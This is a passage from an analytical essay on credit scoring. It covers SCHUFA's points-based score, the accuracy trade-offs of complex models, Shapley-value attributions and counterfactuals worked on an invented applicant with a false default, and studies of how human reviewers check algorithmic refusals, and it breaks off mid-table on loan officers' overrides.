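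Because the points are public, anyone can find the score's oddities. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, on the grounds that they pose no credit risk in this respect. Someone who gets a first card has 0 points for six months, then 14, and 23 after a year, one fewer than before. A monotonic constraint would prevent this dip if the model treated having no card as a card of age zero. SCHUFA may have good statistical reasons for the dip, but few people would have noticed it in a boosted-tree model.

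vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. A man with more than 300,000 euros in cash and no debts objected to his score of 695. A 22-year-old said the score treated being young as a risk. Age is not on BBVA's list, but hardly any 22-year-old can have the 20-year-old bank contract and 15-year-old credit card that together earn 150 points. Other people had lost points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. vzbv selected striking cases and says they do not show how common such problems are.

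The man with the cash has a point about the inputs, because according to BBVA, SCHUFA stores no income, assets or account balances. A score calculated from its files therefore could not reflect his savings, but a lender's reviewer could consider them if the man provided a bank statement.

Another man disputed the date from which SCHUFA counted the age of his address. He said SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for and submitted an official registration certificate, and that it did not tell him where its own date came from.

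*Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), in the banking technology trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, argues that the special scores SCHUFA sells alongside its new score have turned its transparency campaign into a trust problem. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less open than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

### What simpler models cost in accuracy and access

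Recent comparisons on credit data give very different estimates of the accuracy that simpler models lose.

| Comparison | Simpler model | More complex model | Advantage of the complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva, 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe | Logistic regression, AUC 0.734 | Neural network, AUC 0.792 | 0.058 |
| de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, LendingClub loans | Boosted trees with monotonic constraints | Boosted trees without them | A difference in the second decimal place |
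| Braithwaite and colleagues, Nubank customers | Boosted trees on ordinary inputs | nuFormer | 1.25%, relative |

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found by far the largest gap. Out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who does not, the neural network would correctly rank about 58 more pairs. A carefully built scorecard might close some of this gap, because dividing inputs into ranges captures curved relationships that a plain regression can miss. The other two rows compare models that are all hard to follow, so they give little evidence of what a lender would lose by switching to a scorecard.

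There is probably no general figure. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a survey that compared 19 types of model on 176 data sets, most of which were presumably not about credit. Every type came first on at least one data set and last on at least one other, so a lender has to run the comparison on its own borrowers.

Complex models may also widen access to credit. Bauer and colleagues argue that these models can identify safe borrowers with short credit histories. If so, a lender could approve more people without increasing its losses. Supporters of such models could add that an applicant's ability to follow a crude model's arithmetic does not make a refusal fairer.

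Alcarva's results complicate this argument. The logistic regression approved a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background, at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, although it did not use these characteristics as inputs. With the more accurate neural network, the ratio fell to 0.58. This drop suggests that the gains in accuracy may go mainly to people who already had good access to credit. It does not show whether fewer people in the disadvantaged group would get loans, since the ratio can fall while approvals rise for both groups.

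The same study also contains the best evidence for complex models. With a training method that discourages a model from relying on traces of group membership, the ratio rose to 0.84 and the AUC was still 0.765, both better than the logistic regression. A lender that can achieve this would do worse on both measures with the simpler model, so it might do better to keep the complex one and spend the money on decision records and reruns. If the gap on its own data is only in the second decimal place, I think a model that applicants and reviewers can follow is the better choice for small consumer loans.

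Huertas reports SCHUFA's claim that its new score remains highly accurate and that tests by its customers confirmed this. By SCHUFA's count, 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If these shares apply to all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million moved down. The figures show that the new score largely agrees with the old one. To show which predicts better, SCHUFA would have to compare both scores with what the same borrowers later repaid.

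Huertas advises lenders to check whether the SCHUFA score's twelve criteria separate risks finely enough, or whether they need other data or models of their own. A lender that adds bank transactions and a neural network may regain some accuracy. A reviewer could still recalculate the SCHUFA score by hand, but would have to remove transactions from the input and rerun the neural network to learn why the applicant failed.

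## Dividing the score among its inputs and testing changes

The invented lender uses a boosted-tree model, which does not subtract a fixed number of points for a default. To learn how much the default lowered the applicant's score, the reviewer has to run the model on altered versions of her file. He can use the results to calculate an attribution, which divides the gap between her score and a comparison score among the inputs and suggests which input to check first. He can also calculate counterfactuals, such as what she would have scored with a higher income, to see whether a change would have got her the loan.

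### The Shapley value

The reference applicant scores 680 and the applicant 560, so the reviewer has 120 points to divide. Call the default D, the debt ratio (her debts as a share of her credit limits) R, and her income I. He starts with the reference applicant's file and replaces some of its values with the applicant's:

| Inputs at the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 680 |
| D | 620 |
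| R | 650 |
| I | 660 |
| D and R | 580 |
| D and I | 600 |
| R and I | 630 |
| D, R and I | 560 |

The default alone lowers the score by 60 points, and the debt ratio alone lowers it by 30. Together they lower it by 100, because some of the model's trees subtract extra points only from people who have both problems. The reviewer needs a rule for dividing the extra 10 points between the two.

The usual rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Replace the reference values with the applicant's one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which values have already changed, so the Shapley value of an input is its average step over all possible orders. Three inputs have six orders:

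| Order of replacement | Change when D is replaced |
|---|---|
| D, R, I | 620 − 680 = −60 |
| D, I, R | 620 − 680 = −60 |
| R, D, I | 580 − 650 = −70 |
| I, D, R | 600 − 660 = −60 |
| R, I, D | 560 − 630 = −70 |
| I, R, D | 560 − 630 = −70 |

The changes add up to −390, and dividing by six gives −65 for the default. The same calculation gives −35 for the debt ratio and −20 for income. In effect, the rule splits the extra 10 points equally between the default and the debt ratio.

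The general formula for an input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. The score v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 if S contains only one of them. For the default, this gives −60/3 − 70/6 − 60/6 − 70/3 = −65, as before.

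Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, here −65 − 35 − 20 = −120. Bücker and colleagues count this as an advantage over LIME, whose shares need not add up to the prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the black-box model's results for files similar to the applicant's. On a scorecard, the order of the inputs makes no difference, because an input's points don't depend on the other inputs. Each input's Shapley value is therefore the difference between the applicant's points for that input and the reference applicant's.

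A model with 200 inputs has 2²⁰⁰ possible groups of inputs, far too many to run. For most models, software estimates the shares from a sample of groups. For tree models, it can use the structure of the trees to calculate the shares exactly in a reasonable time.

### Changing the file and scoring it again

Re-scoring means running the same model version on changed data. The reviewer tries five changes to the applicant's file:

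| Change | New score | Result with a cut-off of 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Income raised to 2,600 euros | 580 | Refused |
| Debt ratio lowered to 30% | 600 | Refused |
| Both of these | 620 | Approved |
| Number of defaults set to 0, nothing else changed | 630 | Approved |
| The false phone bill removed from the file | 648 | Approved |

Clearing the default would raise her score by 70 points, to 630, although the default's share is 65. The rise is larger because her debt ratio is still high and the extra 10 points disappear along with the default. The reviewer should not use the 65 to predict her new score, because it is an average that includes files unlike hers.

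The 630 is also wrong, because it leaves out the other woman's phone bill but still uses a debt ratio that includes it. The reviewer found this link between the bill and the ratio when he traced the inputs. Without the bill, the ratio is 55%, which lowers the score by 12 points instead of 30. The applicant's income still lowers it by 20, so the correct score is 680 − 12 − 20 = 648.

The false record therefore lowered her score by 88 points. This number does not appear in the attribution, which assigns 65 points to the default and 100 to the default and the debt ratio together. Attributions divide the score among inputs, and the false record feeds two of them. The difference did not affect the outcome here, but with a cut-off of 640, a reviewer who changed only the number of defaults would have upheld a wrong refusal.

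The applicant could pass the cut-off in two ways: by getting rid of the default, or by keeping it and improving both her income and her debt ratio. Researchers call the second kind of advice recourse, meaning steps that would get a refused person approved in future. Recourse is useful when the data are right.

In this case it would be absurd. Her credit limits total 2,000 euros, so a ratio of 30% allows 600 euros of debt, which is exactly the amount of the other woman's phone bill. To make up for a bill she never owed, she would have to pay off all 1,100 euros of her own debts and earn 700 euros more a month. A somewhat smaller improvement might be enough, but the scores above do not show how much smaller. Either improving her finances or correcting the file would work in the model, and only the date of birth on the phone contract shows that the lender should correct the file rather than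 expect her to change her finances.

### From attributions to stated reasons

An applicant usually receives a few reasons in words instead of a list of Shapley values. Large American banks must by law give specific reasons for a refusal, and FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how they produce them. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, wrote the framework with banks in a working group set up under an OCC programme. The framework is a guide to practice and does not measure how accurate the banks' refusal notices are.

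In one approach, the lender calculates each input's share of the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference group. It then adds up the shares of inputs that fall under the same reason, sorts the reasons by size and puts the top few in the notice. Adding shares is valid for Shapley values, but not necessarily for the results of other methods.

FinRegLab illustrates the grouping with a made-up applicant whose file has eight important inputs:

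| Stated reason | Shapley values of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent missed payments on credit cards | 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Using too much of the available credit | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without grouping, a notice with four reasons would list missed card payments four times and leave out the bankruptcy. If the bankruptcy belonged to someone else, the applicant would not learn that it had counted against her. But a lender can also group too broadly. If it merged all eight inputs into "poor credit history", the applicant could not tell what to check.

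The hypothetical applicant's notice would accurately list a reported default, high use of credit and low income, in that order, but she could not tell from it that the first two reasons share a source. Lenders group inputs by meaning, so the default and the debt ratio appear as separate reasons. For the reviewer, the lender could add a second list that groups the same inputs by source record. The phone bill would come first because it affected two inputs.

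The wording of a reason can also introduce errors. Many models treat both very high and very low use of credit as risky, so "credit use too high" would be false for a person who lost points for hardly borrowing. The lender can prevent this by requiring the score to move in only one direction as credit use rises, or by using separate inputs for high and low use. Some lenders also avoid inputs such as debt divided by income, because the two figures come from different sources and the applicant would not know which to dispute.

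Some lenders used to explain a machine-learning model by building a simpler second model that imitated its results and taking the reasons from that. According to FinRegLab, experts now widely agree that this method is not accurate enough, and lenders should not use it for these notices. A reviewer who receives a list of reasons should therefore ask whether they come from the model used to refuse the applicant.

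### Why the ranking can change

For the invented applicant, simpler ways of dividing the points give the same order as the Shapley value:

| Method | Default | Debt ratio | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one of her values into the reference file | −60 | −30 | −20 | −110 |
| Shapley value | −65 | −35 | −20 | −120 |
| Put one reference value into her file and reverse the sign | −70 | −40 | −20 | −130 |

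The choice of reference applicant matters much more, as with the two averages in the commentary on Regulation B. Suppose the lender instead compares her with someone who also has one default, but has a debt ratio of 30% and an income of 2,600 euros. This person scores 620 and just gets the loan. The debt ratio now accounts for 40 points of the 60-point gap, and income for the other 20. The default accounts for none because both applicants have one, so the most serious error in her file disappears from the list of reasons.

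*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) nevertheless argues for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and show where she fell short of qualifying. A comparison with an outstanding applicant does not show this, because the refused applicant did not need to be outstanding to qualify. The argument is a good one when the applicant's data are right. To find errors, a reviewer would do better to calculate the shares against several references and check any input that ranks high against at least one of them.

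FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants as the reference, while others use everyone who applied. A third group measures how far each factor fell below the best score possible, which has the advantage of keeping the reasons the same when the lender moves its cut-off.

Combinations of inputs can also push an important factor down the list of reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons by Shapley value. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds) by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

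The Shapley value splits the 4 units equally, so history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons then lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting credit use alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit use figure were false, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how the score changes when each one is corrected alone would solve this problem, but it would bring back the problem that led the court in Bayreuth to order tests of similar items as a group. Suppose a model subtracts 50 points from anyone with at least one unpaid bill, and an applicant has two. Removing either bill alone doesn't change the score, while the Shapley value attributes 25 of the lost points to each. A reviewer can remove suspicious records one at a time and then together.

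It might seem that one could simply test which explanation is more faithful to the model, but the tests disagree too. One common test removes the factors named in an explanation and measures how much the prediction changes. Another keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the prediction remains. Here they are applied to two possible notices in the example above, where the four factors together add 9.5 units of risk:

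| Factors named in the notice | Risk removed with them | Risk that remains if only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and credit use | 7 | 3 |

The second notice does better than the first on the first test but worse on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can each contradict the others in this way. They conclude that the choice of test has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. This complicates attempts to find the best explanation method for legal purposes in general. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), for instance, ranks methods partly by faithfulness, so its ranking may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

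The shares of individual inputs can also be unstable when the inputs carry nearly the same information. For example, a model may count missed payments over both 30 and 90 days. When the lender retrains it, the new version may rely more on one count and less on the other, although its predictions hardly change. Each count's share then changes, while the sum of the two shares stays about the same. Some lenders use Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that treats related inputs as a group.

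### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

FinRegLab and two Stanford economists ran the largest public test of these tools on credit models (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). They tested tools from seven technology companies and free, open-source tools, using a leading credit bureau's data on a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017. Every company had to explain the same four models: a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model, a small neural network and a large one trained on hundreds of inputs. Four companies also supplied their own models.

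Nobody knows the complete true explanation of a large neural network, so the researchers could not check the tools' answers against correct ones. Instead, they changed the inputs a tool had named as important and observed how the model's prediction changed. They compared this with the effect of changing inputs chosen at random and inputs closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether different tools named the same inputs, and whether people could use the information, for example to improve their chances of approval.

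FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that changing the inputs named by the best tools had a larger effect than changing random or correlated ones. Changing the inputs named by the worst tools had a smaller effect than changing other inputs, and sometimes moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, where lenders most depend on the tools. Many tools based on Shapley values did well, but some did not, apparently because of differences in the software and in how it sampled the data.

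The better tools also agreed with each other more often, though not completely. On complex models, they agreed substantially more once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. This supports the banks' practice of grouping inputs before writing the reasons. No tool was best for every legal purpose, so a lender cannot rely on a brand name or the label "Shapley".

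These tests measured whether a tool describes the model correctly. They did not check the credit data, so a tool can pass even if an input it identifies is false. The vendors have also had more than three years to change their products.

A lender can run a similar test on its own notices. In FinRegLab's version, the lender takes a refused applicant and one of her stated reasons, and replaces all the inputs behind that reason with those of a randomly chosen excellent applicant. It rescores the file and checks that the score has improved and the reason has dropped down the list. It repeats this with several excellent applicants and averages the results. It then does the same for reasons that did not make the notice, to see whether any would have improved the score more. This last step would catch the hidden credit use in the example from Shanklin and colleagues.

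If the lender takes all the inputs for a reason from the same real person, figures such as total debt and average balance are more likely to fit together, but the test still cannot keep the whole file consistent. If the lender swapped only the invented applicant's default, her debt ratio would remain at 85% and the test would return 630. To get 648, the lender would have to know that both inputs came from one bill.

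FinRegLab's summary of the *Framework* explains why banks take on this work rather than keep their older models. In earlier simulations with risk limits typical of mainstream lenders, machine-learning models raised approval rates by as much as 4%. At 2023 levels, that would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

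Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a mathematical argument for this view. The three researchers, who work at universities in Munich and Tübingen, distinguish the decision a lender actually makes from the one it should make by its own standards:

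- The lender should approve an applicant if p(x) > τ, where x stands for her true input values, p(x) is the real probability that people with these values repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts.
- The lender does approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the values in her file.

If the two decisions differ, she has grounds to contest the one she received. The researchers argue that common explanation methods establish only that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar to her, which is a weaker claim.

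For example, a model trained on 800 German loans refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower. Two such similar applications surely deserve the same decision, so one of the decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not show which.

A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows that the approval can be the mistake. Suppose there is one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The lender approves applicants whose predicted probability is above 0.5, but for low values of x its model mistakenly predicts 2x. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets a prediction of 0.40, and the lender refuses her. She discovers that someone with x = 0.26 would get 0.52 and be approved. She has found a real error, but the lender was right to refuse her and should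 have refused the other person too, because both have true probabilities below 0.5.

The researchers prove results of this kind for three methods, each under assumptions that favour the method:

| Method | What the proof assumes | What a conflict then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The two similar people really should get the same decision | A wrong decision about someone nearby |
| LIME | The input really affects risk in one direction, and LIME's simple model fits closely | A wrong probability for someone nearby |
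| Anchors, which finds conditions under which the model nearly always decides the same way | A sound rule requires the opposite decision for enough of these people | A wrong decision about someone nearby |

The assumptions can fail. For example, a lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise similar, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

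The proofs do not cover the Shapley value, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods. They mention in a footnote that one variant of the Shapley value relies on predictions for people very unlike the applicant. No theorem is needed to show that the Shapley value does not reveal errors in the data, because the invented applicant's default has a share of −65 whether or not the debt is hers.

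The loan example should not be taken as typical of lenders' models, because the researchers deliberately let the model fit its training data too closely. It was right about 68% of the time. Since 70% of the loans in the data were good, calling every applicant a good risk would have been right slightly more often. A well-built model would produce fewer such oddities, especially if it were restricted so that a larger loan could never lower the predicted risk, but the logical point does not depend on how common they are.

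### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards.

Wrong input values are the clearest ground for overturning a refusal. If an applicant proves her true values, and the lender's own model would have approved her with them, the refusal is unjustified. This reasoning depends on the model deciding correctly when its inputs are right, which a lender could dispute only by casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else. The hypothetical applicant meets these conditions because her true file scores 648, enough for approval.

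An applicant can also point to disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 40 of them would approve her. Either those 40 are wrong or the other 60 are, so at least 40% of the models misjudge her. This argument assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no reason to prefer the model it chose.

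This evidence shows that many of the models are wrong about her, but not that the lender's model is one of them. If the lender's model refused her, it gave the same result as most of the models. Such a close split is a good reason for a person to review her file, but it hardly justifies reversing the decision without that review.

Finally, the applicant can offer facts that the model never considered, such as savings. Additional information provably cannot increase the average number of wrong decisions if the lender uses it in the best possible way. In practice, the lender has no model for arbitrary new evidence, so the reviewer has to judge how much weight to give it.

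The researchers accept that all this would be expensive. The lender would have to train extra models, read additional documents and let applicants test the model with other values, which might reveal trade secrets. But they argue that a right to contest decisions means little without such evidence, and that a lender that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

A defender of explanation methods could reply that an explanation is useful if it helps someone find an error, even if it doesn't prove one. The reviewer checks the default first because its share is −65, and he discovers that it belongs to someone else. Freiesleben and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for contesting a decision.

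Their preferred remedy is also closer to an explanation than the paper's title suggests. Letting the applicant test the model with her true values produces a counterfactual, which differs from the ones they criticise in where the new values come from. Software that looks for the smallest change leading to approval might suggest a slightly larger loan, while an applicant correcting an error enters the true values. But she has to know all of them. If she knew only that the default was not hers, because no one had traced the bill, she would leave the debt ratio at 85% and get a score of 630 instead of 648.

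Górski's legal criticism of explanation methods is that a statement such as "your age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal" describes how the system works but does not justify the result. He argues that the right to an explanation should include a justification based on legal, procedural and social norms. The lender in the invented case would then have to justify its use of the phone bill, which it could not do.

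A lender that gave only a justification, without a technical explanation, could write a respectable reason for a decision that its model had made on other grounds. Górski's proposal avoids this if the lender has to provide both. Both also have to be understandable. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from explanations of credit decisions, treats comprehensibility as a condition for a valid explanation and for using the rights that depend on it.

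Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should produce the evidence when the lender would rather not find an error. *Institutionalizing Explainability*, a white paper from Frankfurt on credit scoring, suggests treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary institution. This institution could re-score a corrected file without showing the applicant the model or the other woman's contract. It would need the source records as well as the model, because it could not have found the correct score of 648 from the model alone.

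## Whether reviewers notice errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to trust a score too much and uphold a wrong refusal. A reviewer may also give the computer's advice too little weight, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and overrule a sound score on a hunch.

The number of decisions a reviewer reverses does not show which mistake he makes. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong:

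| Reviewer | Wrong refusals reversed | Sound refusals reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Reverses 30% on a hunch | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 62 |
| Checks the data | 15 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 93 |

The reviewer who follows his hunches makes more mistakes than the one who does nothing, even though he looks the most independent. He helps six people whom the software wrongly refused, but only by luck.

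Researchers have mostly studied situations that differ somewhat from a review. Some asked members of the public to judge refusals, and others watched professionals make a first decision with a recommendation in front of them.

### Spotting a wrong input

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, has run the experiment closest to the invented applicant's problem. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults through an online panel and asked them to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five profiles in random order. Each profile came with the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped to reach it, and the participant then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid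 them for correct answers.

The lender had rightly accepted one application and rightly rejected another. It had wrongly rejected the other three, each because of a different planted error:

- **Wrong input data:** the algorithm counted a debt in collection, although the profile showed none.
- **Overreliance on one input:** the algorithm considered only a single debt in collection and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
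- **Failure to consider a relevant input:** the algorithm took several figures into account but not an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm had used the data. The second group saw only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third group saw the same information plus the sources and averages. The fourth group saw everything the third group saw and the exact rule, such as "reject if there is a debt in collection". The table shows how many participants in each group challenged the wrong decisions.

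| Planted error | All data (control) | Items used | Items used, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Overreliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Failure to consider a relevant input | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

More than nine in ten participants noticed the wrong data whatever explanation they saw. The explanations made more difference to whether people knew what was wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among those who challenged this decision, 69% of the control group picked the right reason from a list, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Together, these figures imply that about 63% of the control group both challenged the decision and knew why, compared with about 75% of those who saw only the items used. A reviewer also needs to know what is wrong in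 order to find the record that needs correcting.

However, these participants had a much easier task than a reviewer. They only had to compare two short tables. The profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, showed no debts in collection, and the explanation listed one. The invented lender's reviewer starts with a file in which the false default looks like any other, and only the phone contract contradicts it. The participants were more like the applicant, who knows which debts are hers. The result suggests that people are good at noticing a contradiction when they can see both versions, which is a reason to show applicants the values the model received and reviewers the original documents.

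Participants also had good reason to be suspicious, because three of the five decisions were wrong. Anyone who challenged every rejection would have judged 80% of the cases correctly, close to the control group's average of 82%. Over 90% of participants accepted the correct rejection, so most did not challenge every one. But a reviewer who finds one error a month may not look as hard as someone who has just read a warning and is about to see five cases.

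In a policy brief on human oversight of AI, Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify or improve on an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Walter concludes that companies should use human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm.

### Questioning the rule itself

The explanations in the FCA experiment made people worse at challenging the algorithm's reasoning. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the exact rule, so seeing it must have caused the drop from 71% to 59% in the case of overreliance. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and thought less about whether it was sensible, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Participants who saw how the algorithm used the data did worse overall, yet they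 were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, by 4 to 6 percentage points.

An error is harder to define in these two cases than in the case of wrong data. The researchers called a rejection wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of who would miss a payment. The applicant with an income of £280,000 had recently paid late and was using 80% of the credit limit. Someone who accepted that rejection may have overlooked nothing and simply weighed the facts differently from the researchers. The low percentages therefore partly measure disagreement with the researchers. The comparison between groups is still informative, because participants were assigned at random to see the rule or not.

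A lender's reviewer could make the same mistake. If his screen shows a score of 560 and a cut-off of 610, he can easily confirm that the software applied the cut-off correctly and feel that he has reviewed the case. The experiment cannot show how likely this is, because its participants judged as consumers and had no training as reviewers. A loan officer knows more about lending, but may have applied the lender's rules for so long that he no longer questions them.

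### Knowing when to trust a score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) examined whether people rely on a risk score more when it is right. The researchers asked 732 online workers to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and another 1,156 to estimate whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. For the loan task, they trained a boosted-tree model with seven inputs on LendingClub data. Each participant in that task saw those seven inputs for 40 real borrowers whose outcomes the researchers knew.

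The participants earned more for better predictions, measured by the Brier score:

score = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability of default, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if the borrower repays, and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants score highest on average by stating the risk they believe is correct.

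Green and Chen compared six conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No score | Only the facts about the borrower |
| Score | The facts and the model's prediction |
| Pre-filled answer | The same, with the model's prediction already selected |
| Own judgement first | The facts, then the prediction after they had made their own, with a chance to revise it |
| Explanation | The prediction and the inputs that raised or lowered it most |
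| Feedback | The prediction and, after each answer, what the borrower had actually done |

Every condition except feedback reliably produced better predictions than having no score. People who made their own judgement first did best for both loans and defendants. But no condition led participants to rely on the model more when it was accurate and less when it was not. They also could not tell how accurate they or the model had been.

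To measure reliance, Green and Chen calculated how far the model had pulled each prediction away from what people said without it:

influence = (final prediction − prediction without the model) / (model's prediction − prediction without the model)

If a reviewer first estimates a risk of 20%, then sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the model's influence is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. Ignoring the model gives 0 and copying it gives 1. The model's influence on a perfect reviewer would be near 1 when the model is right and near 0 when it is wrong. A reviewer who always moves halfway to the model's estimate shows neither extreme automation bias nor extreme aversion, but makes that move even when the estimate is wrong.

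The experiment gave participants little chance to improve on the model. They were laypeople, they had no information about the borrowers beyond what the model had, and the researchers had not planted any false data. A reviewer who has obtained the phone contract has a much better chance of improving on the model. The results are more relevant to a reviewer who sees only the inputs and the score, and they suggest he will struggle to tell which scores to distrust.

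Scores may also change what people are trying to achieve. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on Green and Chen's experiments, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw the model's assessment. A reviewer who would have approved an applicant after reading her payslips might hesitate after seeing a predicted risk of default, even if he learns nothing new from it.

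### Professionals who ignore good advice

Experience in banking does not seem to solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

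The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant received a loan worth about 4.30 euros, which a fictional project tripled, and could then return any amount of the total to the lender. The researchers trained two models to predict who would return a lot. One used age, education, income and an interview score. The other, which they called generic, also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

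Each banker then chose between two applicants 12 times, and was paid the amount that one of the chosen borrowers had returned. Some bankers saw no recommendation, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. Those with a model also saw how it had graded each characteristic, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The human resources staff did the same for job applicants, whose performance depended on how many sums they could do in five minutes.

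Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model. But even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. As a result, participants with a model earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

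Without a recommendation, participants tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. They followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. People can therefore ignore most of a model's useful advice and still adopt its bias, so a high override rate does not show that a lender's staff are correcting their model's mistakes.

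The experiment provides little evidence about false records, because the researchers planted none. Choosing between two strangers in a game for a few euros also differs from deciding whether one person should get a loan. Because the researchers did not test their models on separate applicants, following the advice may have looked more profitable than it would be with new borrowers.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. A reviewer with this attitude might notice that a refusal looks wrong and still uphold it because he thinks the lender would want him to. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

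Customers may still like having a person involved. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. A lender could therefore gain its customers' trust with a review that doesn't benefit them.

### What loan officers' overrides achieve

In real lending, unlike in the experiments, officers can learn facts the model does not have. A Chinese company that lends to small businesses used software alone to make lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of the company's officers approved in 2024.

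The company's model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. Software then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model:

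| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approved amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
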